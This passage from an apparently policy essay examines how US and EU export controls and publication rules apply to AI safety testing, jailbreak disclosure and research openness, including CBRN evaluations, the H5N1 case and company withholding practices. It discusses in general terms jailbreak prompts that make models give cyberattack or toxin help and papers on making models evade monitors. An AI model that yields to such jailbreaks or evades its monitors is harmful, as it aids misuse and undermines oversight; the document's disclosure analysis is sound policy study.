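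A developer can't easily claim that such replies are published information. Even if anyone can use the model, each reply goes to one person, and Just Security's article argues that this is not publication.

It is harder to say who the exporter is. The foreign user is the recipient, so the article treats the company behind the model as the exporter, at least when one company both developed and deployed it and keeps the weights closed. That company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Because civil liability for export violations is strict, the company could be liable even if a user jailbroke the model.

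The EAR define the exporter as someone with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A developer controls access to its model but does not choose each reply or know in advance what it will be, so the definition fits the developer awkwardly, though it fits nobody else better. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

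If the developer is the exporter, a company can break the rules during a test as well as when it shares the results. Suppose a Canadian on a company's evaluation team gets an internal model to explain how to produce ricin. The company has made a deemed export to Canada as soon as that person reads the reply. It would have needed a licence before the test, even though it didn't know whether the model could produce anything that required one, and there would have been no export if the model had refused.

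Internal models pose a particular risk because they may be more capable than public ones and lack some of their safeguards. Just Security's article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company would log what employees ask its internal models, screen staff, restrict access, train people in the rules and audit the results. This can keep controlled replies away from people who need a licence to see them, but it does not help if the company wants one of those people to run the test.

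### The rule against supporting weapons work

Another part of the EAR regulates what Americans do rather than the technology they share. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that "US persons", including companies, can't support work on weapons of mass destruction without permission, even if none of the technology involved is otherwise subject to export controls.

For chemical and biological weapons, the rule applies worldwide. The text in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, requires a licence for any contract, service or employment that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of these weapons. An older version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 744.6*, covered work that the person knew "will directly assist" such weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the section in January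 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*.

Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American on a safety team who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They think she has not broken the rule, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. But they worry that the rule's wording will deter researchers, since a violation can lead to prison.

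They are probably right about the law. The rule covers support for weapons work "in or by" some country, and an evaluator who keeps her transcripts in the laboratory is not supporting anyone's weapons work. The danger would be greater if she gave them to someone who might use them.

Publishing a result could therefore be riskier under this rule than withholding it. The section excludes published information and fundamental research from a separate restriction on helping certain foreign chip factories, but it has no such exclusion for weapons work. If an employer paid a scientist to post working instructions that both knew might benefit a weapons programme, section 734.8 would not clearly protect either of them. BIS does not appear to have said whether posting information online could count as this kind of support.

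### OpenAI's request to the White House

In September 2025 the White House asked for comments on regulations that hold back AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) replied that the government should avoid excessive regulation but prevent foreign adversaries and other malicious actors from using American models to make CBRN weapons. OpenAI complained that some existing rules interfered with tests for this danger.

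OpenAI's reply, which its chief global affairs officer Lehane (2025) sent on 27 October, lists export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He asked BIS and the State Department to give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on CBRN "and other sensitive domains", or to confirm that companies do not need them. Companies would use vetted personnel without going through a long licensing process. Lehane also asked the Justice Department for immunity for child safety tests under approved protocols, where evaluators may also have to handle material that the law forbids.

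Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the State Department appears to have answered this question publicly by early December 2026. As of August, BIS had not amended its rule on US persons since January 2025. The BIS summary of the November 2026 chip rule does not mention safety testing. Guidance may not come soon, since *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

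### Guidance and a safe harbour

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that both agencies issue guidance on how companies can get licences for biological evaluations, review applications faster, and guarantee response times. They also propose that the agencies confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security and do not need a licence under the US-person rule.

The second is a safe harbour, made up of a licence exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organisations could run tests with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The government might limit this to people from low-risk countries, and require the organisations to follow biosecurity protocols, screen their staff, keep records for inspection and undergo periodic audits. The same approach would extend to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests.

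The ITAR exemption would make a bigger difference than the EAR exception. British and Canadian experts already need no BIS licence for most pathogen technology, so an EAR exception limited to low-risk countries would add little beyond ricin and saxitoxin, unless BIS included some countries outside the Australia Group. BIS may hesitate to relax the licence requirement for those two toxins, because it maintains that requirement to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

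Even with the safe harbour, evaluators would still need guidance on the US-person rule or an amendment to it, because the rule allows no licence exceptions for weapons work. Nuclear-related safety tests may also come under the Energy Department's rules on assisting foreign atomic energy activities, which BIS and the State Department cannot waive.

Large AI companies and established contractors could probably meet the conditions. A university group with no compliance staff might not, unless it worked under an approved company's protocols. The conditions would also exclude the best available expert if she came from a country they don't allow. Britain's AI Security Institute might be able to use an existing licence exception, which covers some technology for foreign agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. But the agency must need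 the technology for official rather than commercial use, and a test that helps a company decide whether to release a product could serve both purposes.

A safe harbour also creates opportunities for abuse. A test of whether a model can plan laboratory work looks much like a test of whether a drug company would buy the model, so an AI company might describe ordinary product development as safety testing. A foreign intelligence service might try to place someone on an approved team, who could then read a whole collection of successful prompts and expert corrections. Screening evaluators and giving each one only the records they need reduce this risk. Audits would mostly catch abuse after it had happened.

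OpenAI's request offers less protection than Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal. It mentions vetted personnel but not who would vet them, and it doesn't require records or audits. The confirmation about US persons is the easiest part of either plan to support, because it would reassure American evaluators without giving any foreigner access to dangerous information.

Other writers would rather tighten the rules for teams that publish dangerous results than loosen them for teams that withhold them. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests there are "medium-good arguments" for reading the fundamental research exclusion to leave out some of the most dangerous material. That reading would remove the advantage of publishing, but it is hard to reconcile with the present section 734.8, which makes no exception for dangerous results.

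### Do the controls encourage testing?

Export controls may also give companies a reason to test their models. If a public model gives controlled biological information to foreigners, its developer may be responsible for those exports, so it should want to find the problem before release. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to preserve this incentive while making the tests easier.

The incentive works only if companies expect enforcement. If the Law Reform Institute and the Just Security article are right, all four developers in the institute's tests may already have been exporting technical data without authorisation. But the best-known action against a model developer, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, was based on other grounds.

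Liability could discourage companies from testing their models, because testing a model's biological abilities creates a written record of what it can reveal, and that record could become evidence against the company. A company that ran no tests might still face civil penalties, but its files couldn't be used to show that it knew what the model could reveal. The agencies could reduce this problem by protecting companies from liability for running evaluations, but not for releasing a model that failed them.

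A direct duty to report results would be simpler. The Biden administration required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. President Trump scrapped the requirement (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

### Cyberattacks and jailbreaks

Outside the CBRN fields, withholding a result usually has few consequences under the EAR. A general jailbreak prompt contains no instructions for producing a listed item, so a red team can normally keep it secret and still send it to most foreign colleagues without a licence.

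A transcript in which a model writes a listed cyberattack tool, or explains how to develop one, could need a licence, but a general description of the model's hacking ability would not. The US-person rule does not specifically cover cyberattacks, although it restricts support for military intelligence in several countries, including China and Russia.

Export law can treat biology results more strictly than jailbreaks even when the jailbreak would help more with misuse. Suppose a prompt makes a company's model answer questions on any subject, including how to produce ricin. An American evaluator can email the prompt to a British colleague without a licence, but she needs one to email the model's reply about ricin. The prompt could be more dangerous than the reply, because it works for other toxins too. If the British colleague then uses the prompt to ask the model about ricin, the company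 may have exported the same information that the evaluator needed a licence to send.

BIS could also send an "is informed" letter about an unpublished jailbreak. A red team that had kept the jailbreak secret to protect the public would then need a licence to warn a foreign developer whose model had the same flaw. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls the "is informed" letter that BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026 the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

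## Is the intention to publish the right test for AI research?

The argument for leaving open research outside export controls has changed little since the Corson report of 1982 and the White House directive of 1985. Neither document sets it out formally, but between them they rely on four premises:

1. Licences cannot keep published results from rivals.
2. Openness helps the country that publishes more than it helps its rivals.
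3. Fundamental results are a long way from application.
4. The government can classify the results that are truly dangerous.

If all four conditions hold, officials lose little by exempting whatever researchers intend to publish. In AI, licences still cannot control a paper once it is published. But the gains from openness are less one-sided than the Corson panel assumed, many papers describe work that is close to a product, and the government cannot classify most of what the leading companies discover.

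### Would rivals learn it anyway?

Export licensing can't stop an engineer in Shenzhen from reading a result on a public website. Whether withholding the result would keep it from the engineer depends on how easily others could rediscover it. Barnett's figures suggest that a competent laboratory often could, since many important innovations took very little computing to develop. But Epoch AI's experiment with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization suggests that an idea can be hard to think of even when it takes little computing to test, because its agents found only a small part of the improvement without the paper.

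The Corson panel thought controls could not keep information from a determined adversary for long. In AI, even a short delay may be worth having. If a training method gives its owner an advantage for a year before something better replaces it, six months of secrecy protects half that advantage.

A licence requirement does not cause the secrecy, though, because the owner can publish at any time under the EAR. A company that wants to protect its lead can keep its research secret whether or not a licence is required. The premise is therefore still an argument against licensing research that its authors want to publish, but it has no bearing on whether they should want to publish it.

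### Who gains more from openness?

When the panel wrote of "security by accomplishment", it assumed that American laboratories would put open results to use faster than Soviet ones. American laboratories are most likely to have that advantage with an AI method if its gains grow with computing power, because the November 2026 limits on renting chips then slow their foreign rivals.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which a publication matters most because people are skilled enough to apply it but would not have discovered it themselves. The paper applies this idea to misuse, but it also fits competition between countries. A country close behind the leader is in the zone for any result that only the leader could have found, so the case for exempting research because it will be published is weakest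 for results from the frontier.

The case for openness is stronger for alignment research because other countries' use of it can benefit Americans. If a Chinese company adopts an American method that makes its models less deceptive, Americans are safer too, so the national lead is the wrong measure of whether publishing the method helps. The Corson panel had no cause to consider this kind of shared benefit.

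### How far is a paper from a working system?

In January 2022, OpenAI made the models tuned by Ouyang and colleagues the default for its customers, two months before it published the paper. The finding about induction heads looked like basic science, but it reached the designers of a new architecture in less than a year.

Biology has a similar difficulty. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that he sometimes wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences. He said researchers now think about applications from the start because almost all science has to earn back its costs.

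AI agents may shorten the path further. In the 1980s a foreign laboratory that obtained an American paper still needed experienced people to make the method work. An agent that can read a paper, write the code and debug it supplies some of that experience. Epoch AI's agents had mixed success even when they knew of the published method. But if agents keep improving at this work, the Goldilocks zone will extend to less skilled people, who will be able to use each paper with an agent's help.

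The Corson panel set four conditions for restricting a technology, and AI as a field clearly meets one of them, rapid movement from basic science to application. But the panel also required that rivals have no source of their own, and most AI methods would fail that condition because Chinese laboratories do comparable work. Most AI research would therefore stay open even under the panel's test, which looked at content. The exceptions would be militarily useful results that only an American company, or one in a friendly country with equally secure controls, could have produced.

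### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The order also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Officials therefore cannot classify a discovery merely because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

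This mattered less for the federally funded research that Reagan's directive covered. Unless an AI company works under a government contract or otherwise gives the government control of the information, no official can stamp its training method secret. (Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because a separate statute covers them whoever produces them.)

Suppose a federal laboratory tests a company's model and finds that it gives unusually good advice on evading radar. The laboratory can classify its own report. If the company's red team has found the same weakness independently, that classification does not stop the company from publishing the team's finding.

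The government could gain the power to classify more AI research by funding it, but classification would still be a poor tool for alignment work. Most foreign researchers could not take part, and developers without cleared staff could not read the results. The university presidents who protested in 1981 made much the same objection about microchip research.

### Content and caution

The exclusion in section 734.8 does not depend on how dangerous a paper's contents are. It applies equally to a paper on measuring sycophancy and a paper with tested instructions for making a model evade its monitors, provided that the researchers in each case are free to publish and intend to.

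The rule is also harder on authors who hold something back. The best-documented case is from virology. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. About 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but none had caught it from another person. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist who had done a similar study, leave out crucial details when they published.

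Both agreed. According to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), which drew on National Public Radio reporting, this brought US and Dutch export controls into effect because the scientists were no longer sharing their findings in full. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said it had found no practical way to give the full papers only to selected people, and that export controls might have restricted such sharing anyway. This left the board to choose between full publication and none, and on 30 March 2012 it recommended full publication.

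Export law was one reason, but the board had also seen revised papers and heard more from the authors. Still, export law made the middle option harder, and a careful AI team would often want that option. The disadvantage of holding back is largest for biological and chemical results, where caution matters most.

### Adoption, scrutiny and sorting

An alignment method reduces risk only in the models whose developers use it. If an American company finds a way to stop models from hiding their mistakes, it will do much less good unless foreign developers adopt it too. A licence rule would not prevent the company from posting a paper, but it could interfere with the conversations, shared drafts and help with code that developers often need to make somebody else's method work. The exclusion protects all of these while the work is being prepared for publication.

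Shevlane and Dafoe's appendix on accidents supports this argument. When a technology does harm because it is defective, the main remedy is to fix it, so the people who need the knowledge are the developers who would otherwise cause the harm. Publishing a remedy makes it available to them, but they still have to want it, and some will adopt a method because it improves the product and neglect the part that makes it safer.

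Outside scrutiny has also exposed weak safety research. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. A leading machine learning conference had just accepted papers on all nine, but the three researchers broke six completely and one partly. If the inventors had shared their work only with licensed colleagues, developers might have relied on those defences for much longer.

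If a replacement for the exclusion depended on content, someone would have to judge each paper. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability, so a paper's label is a poor guide. The bird flu board had specialists on a single subject and access to the manuscripts, but still reversed itself in less than four months. Officials sorting thousands of AI papers into safety and capability would have less time for each and less agreement about what to look for.

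The objections show that an author's intention is a bad measure of danger, but the replies show that officials would often measure danger badly too. The choice then depends on which mistakes do more harm. An official who wrongly holds back a paper on a widely useful safety method harms every developer who might have adopted it. If the exclusion lets through a working recipe for a weapon, nobody can recall it later. These harms favour a broad exemption with a few narrow exceptions over a general review of AI research.

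### When does disclosure help attackers?

Those exceptions need a basis other than the author's intention. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework provides one by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The same factors affect how much it helps defenders, as do the number of people who would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps attackers more, because defenders can't use a centrifuge blueprint to build a better bunker.

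Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing AI research is often riskier than publishing software vulnerabilities because AI can exploit social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was people's trust in a familiar voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

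Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject this excuse, and think that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, OpenAI could not have justified publishing its work on human feedback just by pointing out that competitors were close behind.

The framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, and a paper that is slightly bad for security may still be worth publishing because of them. It was also a response to the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, when OpenAI delayed releasing the model's weights for fear of mass-produced fake news. Models now refuse dangerous requests, and red teams look for ways around the refusals. The weaknesses they find are sometimes more like software flaws than like people's trust in a voice.

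Take a red team that finds a prompt that makes several models give detailed help with cyberattacks. Suppose first that all the models run only on their developers' own servers:

- **Would attackers find it themselves?** A skilled group might, but most criminals would not.
- **Could they use it?** Anyone who can copy and paste could, so publishing the prompt would help even the least capable.
- **Would the developers find it themselves?** Perhaps not before somebody had used it.
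- **Is there a solution?** A developer can train a classifier to block the technique, as Anthropic did for the Fable 5 jailbreak within about two weeks.
- **Can the solution spread?** The developer installs it on its servers, and it covers every user at once.

The team should warn the developers privately and publish once the classifiers are in place. By then the prompt is of little use to attackers, but other researchers can learn from it and check whether the classifiers work.

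Suppose the prompt also works on a model whose weights are public. The developer can fix the next version, but anyone can keep using the old one without a classifier. Delaying publication then achieves much less, and publishing the exact prompt gives attackers a lasting benefit. The team would do better to describe the weakness in general terms and withhold the prompt.

Whether it is right to publish the prompt in full therefore depends on how developers released their models and on who learns of the finding first. Neither factor affects whether the finding qualifies under section 734.8, and the section favours full publication even where withholding the prompt is safer.

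Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that one project can produce several things to disclose, such as insights, code, weights and easy-to-use tools. Code is most useful to people of moderate skill, who could not rebuild it from the paper, and weights to those who cannot afford the training. A team can therefore publish an insight without publishing a tool, so it makes more sense to assess each output separately than to ask whether the whole project is dangerous.

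### The European test of purpose

The European Union exempts research from its dual-use export controls based on the purpose of the research. The EU (2025) control list excludes information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Basic scientific research means work undertaken principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a practical aim.

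The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which is non-binding guidance, gives two indicators for judging whether research is basic. The first is the Technology Readiness Level, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a system in use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic, levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and higher levels do not qualify. The second is industry funding, which makes the exemption less likely, especially if the sponsor can review papers or claim exclusive use of the results.

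According to the European Commission, controlled technology enters the public domain only once it is available without restriction, so an intention to publish is not enough. Releasing the technology without authorisation could itself be a violation. The Commission's guidance describes a researcher who wants to publish an article containing controlled technology for signal analysers (electronic measuring instruments) in an American journal. A general licence covers exports of that technology to the United States, but she cannot use it because she knows that people in other countries will read the article. She must ask her national authority whether to remove the controlled parts, restrict access to them or apply for an individual licence.

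Software gets less protection in Europe than in the United States, because the EU's basic research exemption covers only technology, while section 734.8 also covers software. However, the EU does not control technology for developing "intrusion software" when researchers share it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. This helps a red team that wants to warn a developer without publishing.

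As in the United States, the exemption matters only for items on the control list. Most AI methods are not on it, so European researchers can publish them without having to show that their purpose was basic research.

### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

Highly pathogenic bird flu was on the European list, and the Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. He at first refused to apply, though he risked up to six years in prison. "We simply will never apply for an export permit," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, because he did not want to create a precedent. He eventually applied under protest, and the responsible minister told parliament in the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) that he had granted the licence on 27 April. *Science* published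 the study that June.

Erasmus went to court to challenge the principle. It argued that the study was basic research because Fouchier wanted to understand how the virus could spread among mammals. It also argued that his methods were already well known. A district court disagreed in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal". They also held that courts should interpret the exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

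Fouchier had called the study basic science, but he had also promoted its value for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which did not help his case. Most scientists would see no contradiction between the two, but under a test of purpose, the benefits a researcher lists in a grant application can become evidence that she needs a licence.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in July 2015. It reasoned that there had been no case to hear because Erasmus had received its licence, so it did not decide whether the research was basic. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyers generally assumed that they still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying.

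The case shows that a European government can treat publishing a scientific paper as an export, which BIS says the EAR do not do. It is weaker evidence that this makes anyone safer. The government approved the paper, and the licence came four weeks after the American board had recommended full publication. Officials did get to examine the contents, which they could not have done under a test of intention. A laboratory with less money and fame than Erasmus might have dropped the paper.

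### The American test of hazard in biology

US policy on risky biology depends on what an experiment might produce. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July, replaced a 2024 policy. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one.

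Research that might produce such an outcome can receive federal money only after independent reviewers confirm that the ban does not cover it. The reviewers should normally report within 90 days. Before applying for a grant, researchers must state in writing whether their project meets either definition. If they deliberately make a false statement, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

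Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. NIH, the main American funder of medical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. The 2024 policy relied partly on lists of agents, whereas the new one relies on judgement about risk. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the new policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear.

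The policy mainly governs which experiments take place, not which papers are published. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, says the government does not intend to impede publication. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. It does not change the export rules.

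The ban does not cover purely computational research, even if the researchers use a model to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. A group of federal agencies will monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

A similar policy for AI would help by having reviewers assess the danger directly and before the work began, when researchers could still change the design. But federal funding rules cannot stop an AI company that takes no federal money. The White House acknowledges the same gap in biology and says it needs new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations.

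The list of outcomes would also be difficult to write. "Spreads more easily" has a fairly clear meaning for a virus, but a model that follows instructions better is more useful to everyone, including criminals. Alignment researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people to study how to detect deception. A rule against research that "seeks" a dangerous property would cover that work, but it might miss a team that made a much larger model more capable, because the team's proposal might never mention danger.

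### How publication can create duties under the EU AI Act

Publishing technology takes it outside the EAR, but may bring it under the EU's AI Act. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on those who supply certain AI systems and models in the EU, rather than controlling exports. The systems and models covered include general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems for uses such as hiring, education and policing.

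Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that the exemption covers use within a laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but not "placing on the market". Uploading a model to a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face might count as placing it on the market, even if downloads are free. If so, researchers who release a model with their paper, as is usual, could take on the duties of a commercial supplier. These can include managing risks throughout a system's life and keeping detailed technical records, and breaches of some rules on high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million.

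The Act's exemption for work published under an open-source licence does not cover high-risk systems, and it relieves suppliers of general-purpose models of only some of their duties. The Act can also apply to researchers outside Europe if their system reaches the European market.

The main counterargument is that making something available on the market requires a "commercial activity", which a university does not ordinarily carry out when it uploads a model. The European Commission's guide to product law does not count occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists as commercial, and the Commission has said that the Act does not apply to research before a system is marketed or put into operation. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" should be read broadly here, because the Act also protects fundamental rights and places duties on public bodies.

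The narrower reading seems better for a university that occasionally shares a model, since the word "commercial" would otherwise add little. The risk is more realistic for a company laboratory whose free model helps attract customers. Wernick and Meding think that regulators are unlikely to make research organisations a priority. They worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against releasing models, and they want the Commission to state when academic publication creates duties. In late 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act and recognised that the research exemptions needed guidance.

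The Act makes one useful distinction that the EAR lack. Its duties apply to AI systems and models, which people can run, so publishing a paper that explains a method creates none.

### Two papers under each test

The induction heads paper and OpenAI's paper on human feedback make a good comparison because the first explains how existing models work and the second describes how to train better ones. Companies published both in 2022. Neither method had its own entry on the American control list. To apply the European test, the table assumes that both were on the European list.

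| Test | Induction heads | Training from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to publish (EAR) | Exempt if the researchers were free to publish | Exempt on the same condition |
| Purpose (EU dual-use rules) | Probably exempt as basic research | Not exempt, so publication needs a licence |
| Hazard (US biology policy, adapted to AI) | Probably no review | Possible review |
| Release (EU AI Act) | No duties from the paper | No duties from the paper, but possible duties from selling access to the models |

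The European test would place the study of induction heads at the bottom of the readiness scale, although its company funding would count against excluding it from controls. The training method would be at the top because it was already in a product. Yet a licensing officer who examined only the training paper would have missed the induction heads study's influence on new architectures.

OpenAI found that its tuned models produced more toxic text than the original GPT-3 when users explicitly asked for it. A hazard reviewer could reasonably have called this dangerous and might have delayed publication. But developers later used the same kind of training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a long delay would have held back a safety tool along with a more obedient model.

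For these two papers, the intention test worked at least as well as the alternatives would have. It would work much worse for a third paper in which a red team published a model's complete, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. A hazard reviewer would see the problem at once, and a European official could require a licence because the instructions have a practical aim. In the United States, section 734.8 would exempt the instructions because the team was free to publish them and intended to do so.

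## How do AI researchers decide what to publish, and what would change that?

A red team and its employer decide whether to ever publish a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. AI researchers have argued about how to make such decisions since at least 2018, when the main reasons for withholding work were fear of misuse and fear of speeding up AI. Companies now also withhold work to protect their lead. This motive is hard to separate from the fear of speeding up AI, because a result that would help a competitor would usually speed up AI too.

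### From closed research to staged release, 2018 to 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

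Soares's main difficulty was predicting where an idea would lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each calculation, which makes a program's errors visible but does not make the program faster. If MIRI's results were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and nobody could tell in advance which kind they were. Soares concluded that MIRI should be prepared for very long delays.

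He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues without worrying about its dangers until they wanted to share it more widely.

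Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers would lose the chance to build on its work. In 2024 the institute made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its staff had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. The research might have stalled even without secrecy, so the change in priorities doesn't show that secrecy failed. But outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped anything dangerous from spreading, because they cannot read what MIRI withheld.

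OpenAI tried a more gradual approach with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four versions. It released the larger ones in May, August and November. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

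The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study how people might misuse the model, but anyone with the paper and a modest budget could still build a similar one. Staged release also works better for models than for methods. A developer can release a small model and watch how people use it before releasing a larger one, but once readers understand a training method, they can apply it at any size they can afford.

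The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and to treat such discussion as normal. It said research managers should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identified bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider how authors had dealt with the consequences, it said, and set up a separate review for risky papers. The coalition did not set a threshold at which an author should withhold work.

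### What companies keep to themselves

More than half of the AI start-ups that have been worth over $1 billion had never led a research paper or preprint, according to a Chinese-language report by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. The report covers a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues, who looked for papers from all 317 start-ups that had been worth that much at some point between 1998 and 2025. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

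The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose. It also leaves out Google, which is not a start-up. Still, the researchers whom 许 quotes were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that patents protect a drug company's published findings, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 transformer paper. Google patented parts of the invention, but he said nobody paid Google for it.

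Google DeepMind has since become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers (summarized in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers sometimes embargoed papers for up to six months and stopped others altogether. These included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models.

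Some of the research DeepMind blocked apparently made Gemini look bad, and some pointed out weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication. If the scientists are right, though, commercial review can suppress findings that other people need to judge a model's safety.

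Anthropic's most contested decision was to withhold evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own research. It had given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to estimate the speedup. They agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

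The arrangement did leave room for criticism. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could describe every redaction that mattered to that conclusion.

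A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December 2026 in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

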